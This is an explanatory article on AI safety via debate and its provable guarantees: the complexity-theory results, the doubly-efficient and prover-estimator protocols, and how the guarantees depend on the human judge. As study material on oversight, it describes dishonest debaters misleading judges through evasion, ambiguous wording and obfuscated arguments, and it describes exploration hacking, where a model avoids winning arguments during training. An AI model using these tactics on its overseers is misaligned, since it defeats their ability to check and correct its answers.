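# Provable guarantees for AI debate and the trust placed in the human judge

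## How debate works and what a guarantee about it would say

AI safety via debate, or simply debate, is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge picks the winner, and both systems learn from the verdict as a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It addresses the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to give accurate feedback to a system whose work is too long or too difficult for its supervisors to check themselves. Since 2018 theorists, many of them at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, have proved that under certain rules the debater with the true answer can win. Most of these proofs take the human judge's answers as given, so their value depends on what one can assume about the judge.

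### The game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy on the other. The judge follows a plain-language instruction, for example to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing.

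Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers first and says Alaska. Bob then says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, and leaves out other possible arguments, such as Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer.

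Debate relies on the fact that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gives the example of gymnastics, which he is bad at, though he can tell when someone else has done a graceful flip. Some answers look fine but have a hidden flaw, so the judge needs an opponent to point it out. The criticism may also be wrong, in which case the judge needs a reply to it.

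*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer example from software. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up a version number and doesn't need to understand the code.

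The 2018 proposal's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues say this has to be tested empirically in each setting.

A single debate shows very little about which answer is correct. Beth Barnes, who ran early debate experiments with human players, explained in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, that a transcript in which Alice wins is evidence for her answer only if Bob played reasonably and raised the available criticisms, because almost any argument can beat a poor opponent. This is why debate is a training method. Two debaters, usually copies of one model, play many games, and training on the verdicts encourages each copy to find flaws in the other's arguments. The hope is that the model eventually gives correct answers because incorrect ones no longer win. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board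 game Go, where an amateur cannot rate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and where one game between strong players is some evidence about which opening moves were good.

The human judge need not read every debate, because a separate model can learn to predict human verdicts and stand in for the judge most of the time. After training, the 2018 design drops the debate and uses the answer directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) still runs the debate at that stage, but without a human, and accepts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. In both designs a human judges debates during training, and the judge's mistakes can remain in the finished system.

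### A debate over eight numbers

A scaled-down version of an example in the 2018 paper shows how a debate exposes a flaw. In the original, the debaters argue over how many prime numbers lie below an enormous limit.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many of the eight numbers from 88 to 95 are prime. The correct answer is one, 89, but Alice answers two because she also counts 91, which is easy to mistake for a prime but equals 7 × 13. In this version, as in most of the later theory, only Alice gives an answer, and Bob's task is to find what is wrong with it. Alice must split the disputed range in half and state a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to the disputed claim. Bob then chooses which half to pursue.

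| Claim under dispute | Alice's split | Bob's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88–95 contains two primes | 88–91: two; 92–95: none | 88–91 |
| 88–91 contains two primes | 88–89: one; 90–91: one | 90–91 |
| 90–91 contains one prime | 90: not prime; 91: prime | 91 |

After three choices, one small question remains, called the leaf question. Here it is whether 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7 and sees that it is not, so Alice, who said it was, loses. Seven of Alice's eight answers about single numbers were true, but the judge checked only the false one.

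Because the two halves must add up to the total, a wrong total means that at least one half is wrong too. Alice can choose where to put the error but cannot get rid of it. If she had said "one" and split truthfully, Bob would have had no error to find, since every path would have ended at a true answer.

Doubling the number of leaves adds only one choice, so sixteen leaves take four choices and a million take about twenty. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Debate is efficient with your time* for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple yes-or-no operations. The debaters take turns choosing a branch on the way down from the circuit's output to one of its inputs. The judge has to read only their choices, at most one per layer, and the input they reach. For a circuit three layers deep, the judge reads at most four bits.

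If Bob picks each half by flipping a coin, he reaches 91 in one debate out of eight on average. In the other seven, the judge sees a true leaf and Alice wins with a false total. This illustrates Barnes's warning about single transcripts. Alice also wins if Bob plays perfectly but the judge mistakes 91 for a prime.

### Three claims inside one

The claim that debate yields correct answers combines three claims, which require different kinds of evidence. The first is that the rules of the game make honesty the best strategy, which is a question for mathematics. The second is that training produces systems that play close to that strategy, which is a question about machine learning. The third is that the judge answers the leaf questions correctly, which is a question about people.

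The example can fail at each of these points separately. The rules are at fault if they leave out the addition rule, because Alice can then falsely claim two primes and state the true count for each half, leaving Bob no false half to choose. If Bob chooses a half at random, he has had too little training or the wrong kind. If the judge believes that 91 is prime, the answer is wrong even though the rules are sound and both debaters play well.

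*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a given use. This one claims that training has brought the debaters close to the game's equilibrium, and that debaters at such an equilibrium rarely give wrong answers. It separately assumes "good human input", meaning that human answers reward correct answers reliably enough over the range of questions that actually reach the judge. The training claim is far from secure, because a model might avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and write that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees against it.

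Four years earlier, in the AXRP interview, Barnes had distinguished what can be proved about debate from what depends on the judge. She said that "you can prove things about the sort of game structure" and about how play will unfold. The remaining question is whether a human judge will decide correctly when the debate is designed so that the judge should have what a correct decision requires.

Her framing concedes a good deal, because better rules can often fix the problem of missing information, and she had spent much of her time on such fixes. In her experiments, people who knew physics debated physics problems before judges who knew little physics, hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. When a dishonest player found a way to win, she and her colleagues tried to change the rules to block it. One player, for instance, used "the iceberg" to mean the ice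 alone in one part of an argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. They responded by letting the opponent question a copy of that debater saved before the later argument, which could not know which meaning would be convenient. The question she says remains is about a judge for whom all such fixes have worked.

She did think that one might prove conditional results, of the form "if humans make mistakes at this rate", then such-and-such follows. The rate itself would have to come from outside the proof. She also expected the final assurance to sound more like "we can't do any better" than like a reason for trust. These were interview remarks, but the theorems do have the conditional form she described. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box.

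### The judge as an oracle

Such a black box is called an oracle in complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computation problems require. An oracle answers any question in a single step. A procedure with black-box access to an oracle can query it and use the answers, but cannot inspect how the oracle produces them.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes H for the human oracle and M for a computation that consults it. Given unlimited time and patience, one could run M in full, which means breaking the question down completely, asking the human every leaf question, and combining the answers into a result, M(H). In the example above, M queries H about all eight numbers and counts the yeses. On questions of real interest, M takes far too much work to run in full. A question that splits into ten parts at each of six levels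 has a million leaves. Debate is a shortcut to M(H) that uses the debaters' knowledge to decide which leaf to ask the human about.

So when a theorem guarantees that a debate gives the correct answer, "correct" means equal to M(H). Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, writing that in their motivating case, a language model that drafts laws or contracts, "correctness is defined by human judgement". H therefore determines the right answer and is also used to check, at the end of a debate, whether a debater gave it.

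If H is the judge who believes 91 is prime, then M(H) is two. By the theorem's standard, a debater who answers "two" is honest and wins. A debater who answers "one" loses, because they must at some point declare that 91 is not prime. The proof is valid, but the winning answer is false. Anyone can detect this error by long division, which does not depend on the judge. It is less clear what independent check would work for the example Li and colleagues use, which is whether a statistical modelling assumption in a social-science paper is justified.

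The debaters' knowledge enters the model in the same way. In the 2023 paper, both the judge and the debaters can query H. The paper explains that in practice a real person answers queries from the judge's side, while a debater querying H is predicting what a person would answer. The honest strategy in these theorems therefore relies on predicting human judgement well. The model does not cover whether the predicted answers match the facts.

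Irving's essay makes it an explicit premise that M(H) is safe. For that to hold, M has to ask often enough to correct for noise, because people vary and his H returns a spread of possible answers. People also make systematic errors, which recur whenever a certain kind of question comes up. Asking again does not help with those, so M would have to reach its conclusion through other questions. "This is a lot to ask of M!" Irving writes, and in part of the essay he looks for protocols that tolerate a limited share of such errors.

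### The terms of a guarantee

A protocol is a full set of rules for a debate, and theorists judge protocols by two properties. Completeness means that an honest Alice defending a correct answer can win whatever Bob does. In the example, Alice says "one", splits truthfully, and wins along every path. Soundness means that a false answer loses to an honest Bob whatever Alice does. If Alice says "two", Bob wins by following the false half down to 91.

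The 2023 paper states both with probabilities. If the true answer is yes, an honest Alice must convince the judge with probability at least *c*. If the true answer is no and Bob is honest, Alice must not be able to convince the judge with probability above *s*, whatever strategy she uses. The definition requires *c* to be more than one half and *s* to be less. When nothing in the game is random, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0.

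Repeating the debate can turn a small chance of catching a lie into a large one. The coin-flipping Bob has at least a one-in-eight chance of catching a false total in each debate. Because an Alice who tells the truth never loses, a single loss exposes the false answer, and 35 debates raise the chance of exposure above 99 per cent. This assumes that the judge rules correctly on the leaf each debate reaches. Repetition does not help a judge who is wrong about 91.

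To connect the rules with training, theorists use equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider a protocol successful if every equilibrium of its game leads Alice to correctly answer almost all questions from a given distribution. This average-case guarantee permits a few failures, while a worst-case guarantee covers every question.

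The kind of equilibrium a theorem establishes also matters. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative no matter how the opponent plays. Telling the truth about the eight numbers is dominant for Alice because it wins whatever Bob does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and picks the best reply. For example, if a goalkeeper must visibly choose a corner before a penalty kick, the striker shoots at the other corner, but has no dominant strategy because the best shot depends on the goalkeeper's choice.

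For soundness, the Stackelberg version guarantees only that Bob has some winning strategy against each dishonest Alice, and Li and colleagues point out that this strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Both debaters keep changing during training, so a strategy tailored to one Alice may stop winning, whereas a dominant strategy stays right whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues claim that training towards dominant strategies is much more stable in practice. This is plausible, but their theorems are about the game, not the training.

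The remaining terms describe how difficult a problem is. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. In long multiplication, for example, doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work. Theorists treat polynomial time as roughly the limit of what is feasible. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. For example, a single division confirms that a proposed factor divides a huge number, even if the factor took a long time to find. PSPACE contains the questions that a procedure can answer with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A computer can go through the possible games one at a time and reuse the same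 memory, but there are astronomically many of them.

Irving and colleagues used these classes to describe which questions debate might let a judge settle. A judge who works alone in polynomial time can settle only polynomial-time questions. The same judge can settle NP questions when shown a single proposed solution, and all PSPACE questions when two debaters play perfectly. They presented this as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. For the theorem, they also replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm that takes a statement and returns true or false.

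## Proofs that honesty wins when the judge's answers are taken as correct

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time algorithm as the judge so that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The proof follows almost directly from the textbook result that any PSPACE question can be written as a formula in which "there is" alternates with "for every". Such a formula already describes a game between two players.

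### A formula played as a debate

Suppose x, y and z can each be 0 or 1, and consider the claim that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z for which at least one of x and y is 1 and z differs from y. Alice defends the claim, so she chooses x and z, the values that come after "there is". Bob disputes it and chooses y. The judge then checks whether the three values meet both conditions.

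Alice opens with x = 1, which meets the first condition whatever Bob does. After Bob chooses y, she chooses the opposite value for z. She wins whichever value he chooses because the claim is true. If she had opened with x = 0, Bob could have won with y = 0. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could win by copying her z, so the claim with that order of moves would be false.

The judge checks one combination of values out of eight. With a hundred variables, the judge still checks only one, out of about 10³⁰.

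The same halving as in the debate about primes can turn any PSPACE question into such a formula. Suppose the question is whether a program outputs "yes". Alice claims that it does and states the computer's complete state halfway through the run, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one step remains for the judge to check. A computer whose complete state fits in 1,000 bits has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so it can run for at most that many steps before it repeats a state, and a thousand halvings reduce the whole run to a single step. This works only for deterministic programs, because a program that tosses coins has no single correct halfway state for Alice to give.

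The polynomial hierarchy lies between NP, for which one statement from Alice is enough, and PSPACE. A reply from Bob takes debate up one level, and each further turn adds another. Irving and colleagues match the levels to kinds of machine learning. Supervised learning corresponds to a judge who supplies the answers, reinforcement learning to a judge who only scores them, and games to debates with several rounds.

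Although the judge's task is easy, the debaters' may be hard. With three variables, Alice can see at once that x = 1 works. With a hundred, she may have to search, and a computer that tried a billion billion combinations a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. On AXRP, Barnes illustrated what can go wrong without it using RSA-2048, a number with two enormous prime factors that are very hard to find. A debater could claim that the number has no factors and offer as evidence that the opponent cannot name any. An opponent with unlimited power would name one. The programme's host pointed out that a fast test can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, but debaters cannot count on having such a shortcut for every hard problem. Arguments whose flaw neither side can feasibly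 find are called obfuscated arguments, and the 2018 theorem does not cover them.

The theorem requires the judge to follow a procedure that suits the problem, takes in the whole exchange and never misjudges the final position. The mathematician can choose a different judge for each problem, but the designers of a real debate must work with people as they are. Irving and colleagues infer that there is some threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do. They leave open whether people are above it. One of their worries is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

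### Two rules that take work off the judge

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates that people played at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. When the players could write freely, the dishonest one often ignored a question, pretended not to understand it or changed the subject, and the judge lost track of which objections had been answered. The team therefore adopted a stricter format in which players split an argument into a few short claims, the debate moves on to one disputed claim, and only the last and narrowest dispute decides the winner.

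Someone must then pick the disputed claim. In the debate over eight numbers, only Alice made claims, so Bob could pick. When both debaters argue for an answer, each can accuse the other of a mistake. Barnes said on AXRP that a judge listening to two physicists cannot tell which accusation to pursue, but the physicists know. Her solution is to let a debater choose in return for a small deduction from their score.

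Suppose a win earns 100 points and each choice deducts 2. An honest debater who needs 20 choices to isolate a false claim loses 40 points and ends up 60 ahead. A dishonest debater who makes 20 choices against an honest opponent loses the same 40 points, arrives at a true claim and loses the debate as well. The penalty per choice must be small enough that winning the longest debate still earns more than the choices deduct, which with these numbers means fewer than 50 choices. The penalty also discourages stalling. Without it, a losing debater could steer the debate to a pointless question on which nobody can win, and if every debate ends in a draw, the verdicts are useless for training.

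Under this rule, the judge doesn't have to guess where the error is. The debaters must know where it is, and the judge must recognise it when the debate reaches it. In the written rules from 2019, the team had not yet decided how to make the choice, and let the dishonest player choose as a worst case.

Narrowing the debate this way caused a new problem, because short claims without their context are easy to read in two ways. The iceberg debate was about what happens to the water level when a floating iceberg containing an air bubble melts. The dishonest player argued that the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The two steps of this argument rely on different readings of "the iceberg". If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but a spill does not follow, because the total for ice and air together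 need not change. If it means the ice and the air, an increase would cause a spill, but the displacement does not increase.

The team's remedy, called cross-examination, is to question a saved copy of the debater. Here the honest debater asks a copy saved just after the claim whether "the iceberg" includes the air. That copy cannot know what is now in dispute. If it answers "ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling, and if it answers "ice and air", the claim that displacement increases. The rules also allow the same question to be put to perhaps ten fresh copies. Copies that chose a reading at random would all agree only about once in 500 attempts, and the honest debater can show the judge any contradiction. A copy might also refuse to give a straight answer. Barnes and colleagues hoped that quoting the evasion would then be enough, but they thought some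 mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

In the formal model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and allows proofs of exponential length. The halving debate works only if each midpoint state is short enough for the judge to read. If a state is too long, Alice can give only a rough description and change its meaning later, as in the iceberg example. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the game for any single bit of any state. If the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a complete record that Alice never wrote down. Bob can find the faulty step in that record, and the step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. The argument assumes that Bob, as a copy of the same model, can predict what Alice's copies would answer.

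Barnes and colleagues had doubts about how such a game would behave in training. A debater does well if its copies agree with each other and if its opponent cannot predict them, but these aims conflict. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but cannot coordinate secretly. They think the formal version of their game has no equilibrium, in which case training would have no stable point to settle at.

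The judges were told to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. Any claim that both debaters accept then counts as true, and good evidence of a lie settles the debate, so the judge does not have to weigh two large arguments against each other. In reality both debaters may be lying, but this does not affect optimal play if the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time. The rules require this of the judge, but training may require more, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a debater no credit for becoming less dishonest.

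### Honest debaters with limited time

The 2018 theorem does not cover debaters with ordinary computing power, for whom lying might be easier than refuting a lie. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by considering only problems that M, the full procedure of consulting the human oracle, could settle in T steps. For these problems, the honest debater needs only about T log T operations, little more than carrying out M once, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. They call such debates doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge do limited work.

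In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out the result of every step of M, and Bob names one step he considers wrong. The judge checks whether that step follows from the earlier results it uses. If the step is a matter of judgement, the judge checks it by asking the human oracle one question.

The proof is equally simple. If Alice is honest and her final answer is correct, every step follows from the ones before, so Bob has no faulty step to point to. If her final answer is false, at least one step does not follow, because correct steps would have led to the correct answer. Bob finds the faulty step by carrying out M himself. The human has to judge only that step, however many steps M has.

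This protocol relies on a broad definition of cross-examination that also lets the judge read selected parts of a transcript and skip the rest. Without that definition, the debaters can go back to halving. The judge then still answers a constant number of questions but has to read about log T complete states of the computation, each of which can be long.

Competition between two debaters makes efficient checking possible when a computation includes questions to a black box, such as a human judge. For tasks with precise mathematical definitions, one prover can be enough. In classical complexity theory, a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of any true PSPACE statement. For NP, the PCP theorem shows how to encode a solution so that reading three random bits is a meaningful check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these results become false when the computation includes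 black-box questions.

The protocol also covers plans. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in university students and leaves the method to the AI system. Alice proposes a plan for reviewing the literature and justifies each part, and M becomes the procedure of checking the justification and then carrying out the plan. The theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has a sound plan, so it doesn't cover the work of finding one.

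This version requires the judge to have a fixed yes or no answer to every question, and the debaters must be able to predict those answers. The theorem also requires that M exist, so that a very patient person could in principle have checked the whole transcript. If a system reaches its answer by a method that has no such transcript of manageable length, the theorem does not apply to it.

### A judge whose answers vary

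People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a human oracle that answers each question "yes" with some probability. In the caffeine review, one step excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. If three raters in four would call a study clearly flawed, an honest Alice states a probability of 3/4 at that step. Because the oracle's answers vary, the procedure M's output varies too. M's answer counts as yes if it outputs "yes" more than two-thirds of the time, and as no if it outputs "yes" less than one-third of the time.

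Small errors in the probabilities can add up over many steps. Suppose M makes 1,000 queries and outputs "yes" only if every answer is yes. If the true probability of each yes is 99.89 per cent, M outputs "yes" 33 per cent of the time. At 99.96 per cent, it does so 67 per cent of the time. Alice could therefore turn a no into a yes by overstating every probability by 0.07 percentage points.

The theorem excludes such cases with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how sensitive M is to changes in the human oracle. M is K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most δ on every question changes the probability that M outputs "yes" by at most Kδ. In the example of 1,000 required yeses, K is at least 480. If M asked the same 1,000 questions but output one answer picked at random, K would be 1.

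The protocol sets *d* = 150K and *r* = 192 *d*² log 100, and goes through M in order.

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is yes, given the record so far.
2. The debaters produce a random number between 0 and 1 together. Each supplies a number, and they add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. Separate copies supply the numbers, which stops either debater from adjusting theirs to the other's. If one of the numbers is random, so is the result.
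3. Alice records "yes" if the random number is no greater than her stated probability, and "no" otherwise.
4. Bob may stop at any step and dispute the probability. If it concerns a human judgement, the judge collects *r* answers to that one question. Alice loses if the share of yeses differs from her figure by 1/(4*d*) or more, and wins otherwise.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded result decides it without any human judgement.

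The debaters in effect simulate one run of M, using Alice's probabilities in place of the real ones. Bob catches large misstatements but misses small ones. As long as each small one is below 1/*d*, the Lipschitz condition keeps their total effect on the outcome below K/*d*, which is at most 1/150. After allowing for sampling error, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness of 3/5 and soundness of 2/5. Taking the majority verdict over about 130 debates raises reliability to 99 per cent.

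The theorem requires the oracle to have a stable probability for each question and to answer independently each time. One person answering the same question repeatedly would not meet this requirement, because they would remember their earlier answers. The theorem holds even if most people are wrong. If three-quarters of raters wrongly think the study is flawed, an honest debater still states 3/4. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work with an oracle that is wrong on some questions.

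It also requires the debaters to be very accurate. In the proof, honest Alice estimates each probability to within 1/(8*d*). Even for K = 1, that is one part in 1,200, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may attribute too much power to AI systems by assuming they simulate human judgement this accurately, and they ask whether approximate predictions would be enough.

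### How large a constant can be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the amount of human judgement in these protocols as constant, and for the judge with fixed answers that constant is one question. For the judge whose answers vary, the published formula gives much larger numbers. With K = 1, *d* is 150, and the formula gives 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 19.9 million. So if Bob disputes a single judgement in the caffeine review, the protocol requires nearly 20 million answers about that one study. If Alice said 75 per cent, she wins only if the share of yeses falls between roughly 74.83 and 75.17 per cent.

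| K | Margin allowed in Alice's probability | Answers needed for one disputed judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/600 | 19.9 million |
| 10 | 1/6,000 | 2.0 billion |
| 480 | 1/288,000 | 4.6 trillion |

"Constant" means that the number does not grow with T as long as K stays the same. For the same K, a contract a hundred times longer needs no more human judgements to settle a dispute. The number can still be large, because it grows with the square of K, and K can increase with the length of the task, up to roughly T. The 2023 paper notes that the protocol saves work only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

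Asking people every question in M once takes at most T answers and gives the right result at least two-thirds of the time, a slightly better guarantee than one debate provides. Even with K = 1, a disputed debate therefore saves human effort only if M contains more than about 20 million questions. For the procedure with 1,000 required yeses, a single dispute could take 4.6 trillion answers, compared with 1,000 for asking every question directly. The comparison depends heavily on how large K is for a realistic task, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not estimate K for the caffeine review.

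Better analysis would reduce these figures. For K = 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that is tighter here than the one in the paper's proof, gives the judge the same reliability with about 3.3 million answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The formal version has different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt. No analysis can remove the need for many answers, though, because the judge's probability has to be measured to within a fraction of a percentage point. A model trained to imitate human raters could supply millions of answers cheaply, but the guarantee would then apply to the model's judgement, and to people's only as far as the imitation is accurate.

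### How much of the debate the judge has to read

Reading also takes human time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the input and transcript together, to decide a debate correctly. A debate that descends through a circuit one layer at a time makes the judge read more bits than necessary if the circuit has many layers but few gates.

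Cross-examination in the broad sense does better. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit, and Bob names one gate whose output he disputes. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's value for the gate and her values for its two inputs. In a circuit with a million gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates.

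The same method extends to everything in PSPACE. The 2018 theorem provides a debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide after reading all of it. In the 2026 version, Alice also works through the judge's decision procedure in writing, gate by gate. Bob points to one gate where she went wrong, and the judge checks only that gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an input of *n* bits, the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with polynomial-length advice that depends only on the length of the input.

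No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one after seeing the earlier ones, could look at fewer than 2^ℓ different places. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, those places must include all of them, so the judge has to read at least about log *n* bits, or 20 for a million-bit input. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most three bits if the error rate must stay below one-third. Proving that some problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, needs as many as log *n* + 6 bits would also be very hard, because it would show that the problem needs circuits with at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound so far for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

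The query bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove depends on the size of the judge's decision procedure. If that procedure is a circuit with *n*³ gates, the bound for a million-bit input is 63 bits, which is still very little to read. They conclude that such an input needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is, which is somewhat too strong because 20 is the lower limit.

The 23 or 63 bits and the 20 million answers in the 2023 protocol measure different things. The 2026 paper counts the bits read by a judge that is a circuit known to everyone, makes no errors and only has to apply one logical operation. Its debaters again have unlimited power. To write out the judge's reasoning gate by gate, Alice needs a complete description of how the judge decides, and nobody has such a description of a person. The paper's open problems include judges whose workings are hidden and questions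 to a human oracle.

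## Proofs for arguments too large for the debaters to check

The 2023 protocol lets an honest debater win with limited computing power, but Alice must be able to write out every step of the procedure M. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that for a large change to a program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before Bob raised any objection. When the full argument is too long to write out, the debaters have to go back to splitting a claim into parts and pursuing one at a time, as in the debate over eight numbers. Bob won that debate because he knew that 91 is not prime, but in 2020 Barnes and her colleagues found that a dishonest player can often split a claim so that the honest player doesn't know where the error is.

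### Obfuscated arguments

The problem came up in the physics debates at OpenAI, after the team changed the rules to stop evasion and ambiguous wording. Dishonest players defended wrong answers with large collections of plausible claims. The honest players knew the answer was wrong, and therefore that at least one claim was false, but they could not say which. In a debate about a ball on a string, the honest player doubted every part of the argument equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

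Elementary logic is enough to build such an argument. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement P that neither debater can settle and that seems about as likely to be true as false. She makes two claims, "P" and "if P, then F", which together imply F. An "if … then" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. F is false, so the second claim is wrong if P is true, and the first is wrong if P is false. Exactly one of them is wrong, and Bob has to settle P to find out which.

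Alice can split each claim again in the same way. To defend P, she picks another unsettled statement Q and claims "if Q, then P" and "if Q implies P, then P". Each round doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and if Bob guesses at every split, he has one chance in 1,024 of ending at the false one.

The number RSA-2048, from Barnes's earlier example, presents the same difficulty. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that it is not prime. If Alice still claims that it is prime, she can divide the range up to that number into intervals and say that none of them contains a factor. At least one interval must contain a factor, but Bob would have to factor the number to find it.

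In the debate over eight numbers, a wrong total meant that one half was wrong, and Bob then pursued that half. In an obfuscated argument, a wrong conclusion still means that some part of the argument is wrong, but Bob can't tell which part to pursue.

Bob can say that a long argument must contain an error somewhere, whether or not it does. The judge would find it hard to tell if he is right, because almost every step is correct even in a false argument. A judge who trusts any argument that Bob cannot refute will accept false answers, so soundness fails. If the judge instead rules against Alice whenever Bob claims there is an error, a dishonest Bob can get true answers rejected, and completeness fails.

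In 2020 the evidence for this was a method for constructing such arguments and a handful of worked examples. Barnes's team reported that they could build them for all the physics questions they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, because dishonest players already had simpler ways to cause confusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call obfuscation "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning that debaters may tend to drift towards it, but a few debates between people cannot establish that trained models would do so.

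In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes thought it plausible that her general method of construction fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Irving replied that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, but does not have to find the flaw. Alice then picks the sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this for *d* levels. The judge then judges the last sub-claim directly, and the score depends on how far Bob's estimate was from the judge's answer.

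Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten sub-claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his figure is too low. In nine debates out of ten the sub-claim is true, and she gains 0.1 points, the distance from 0.9 to 1. In the tenth it is false, and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she said "too high". To gain on average, she would need to know something about the sub-claims that Bob's figures do not reflect.

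Bob's probabilities must also be consistent with each other, so he gives one for every combination of true and false answers. Here he says that exactly one of the ten answers is false and that each is equally likely to be false. The conclusion, which requires all ten to be true, then has probability zero, which matches what he said about it at the start. At each level the protocol compares the new probabilities with the earlier one, and Alice scores if they disagree in the direction she predicted.

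The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ from one level to the next. If Bob lies about the original claim, he must eventually either switch to honest figures or have his figures compared with the judge's answer. If Alice has told the truth throughout, she then gains more than she could have lost earlier. She also gets a small reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1) at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

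An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective, where the conclusion follows the majority. To overturn it, one-sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims, one error is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 10.

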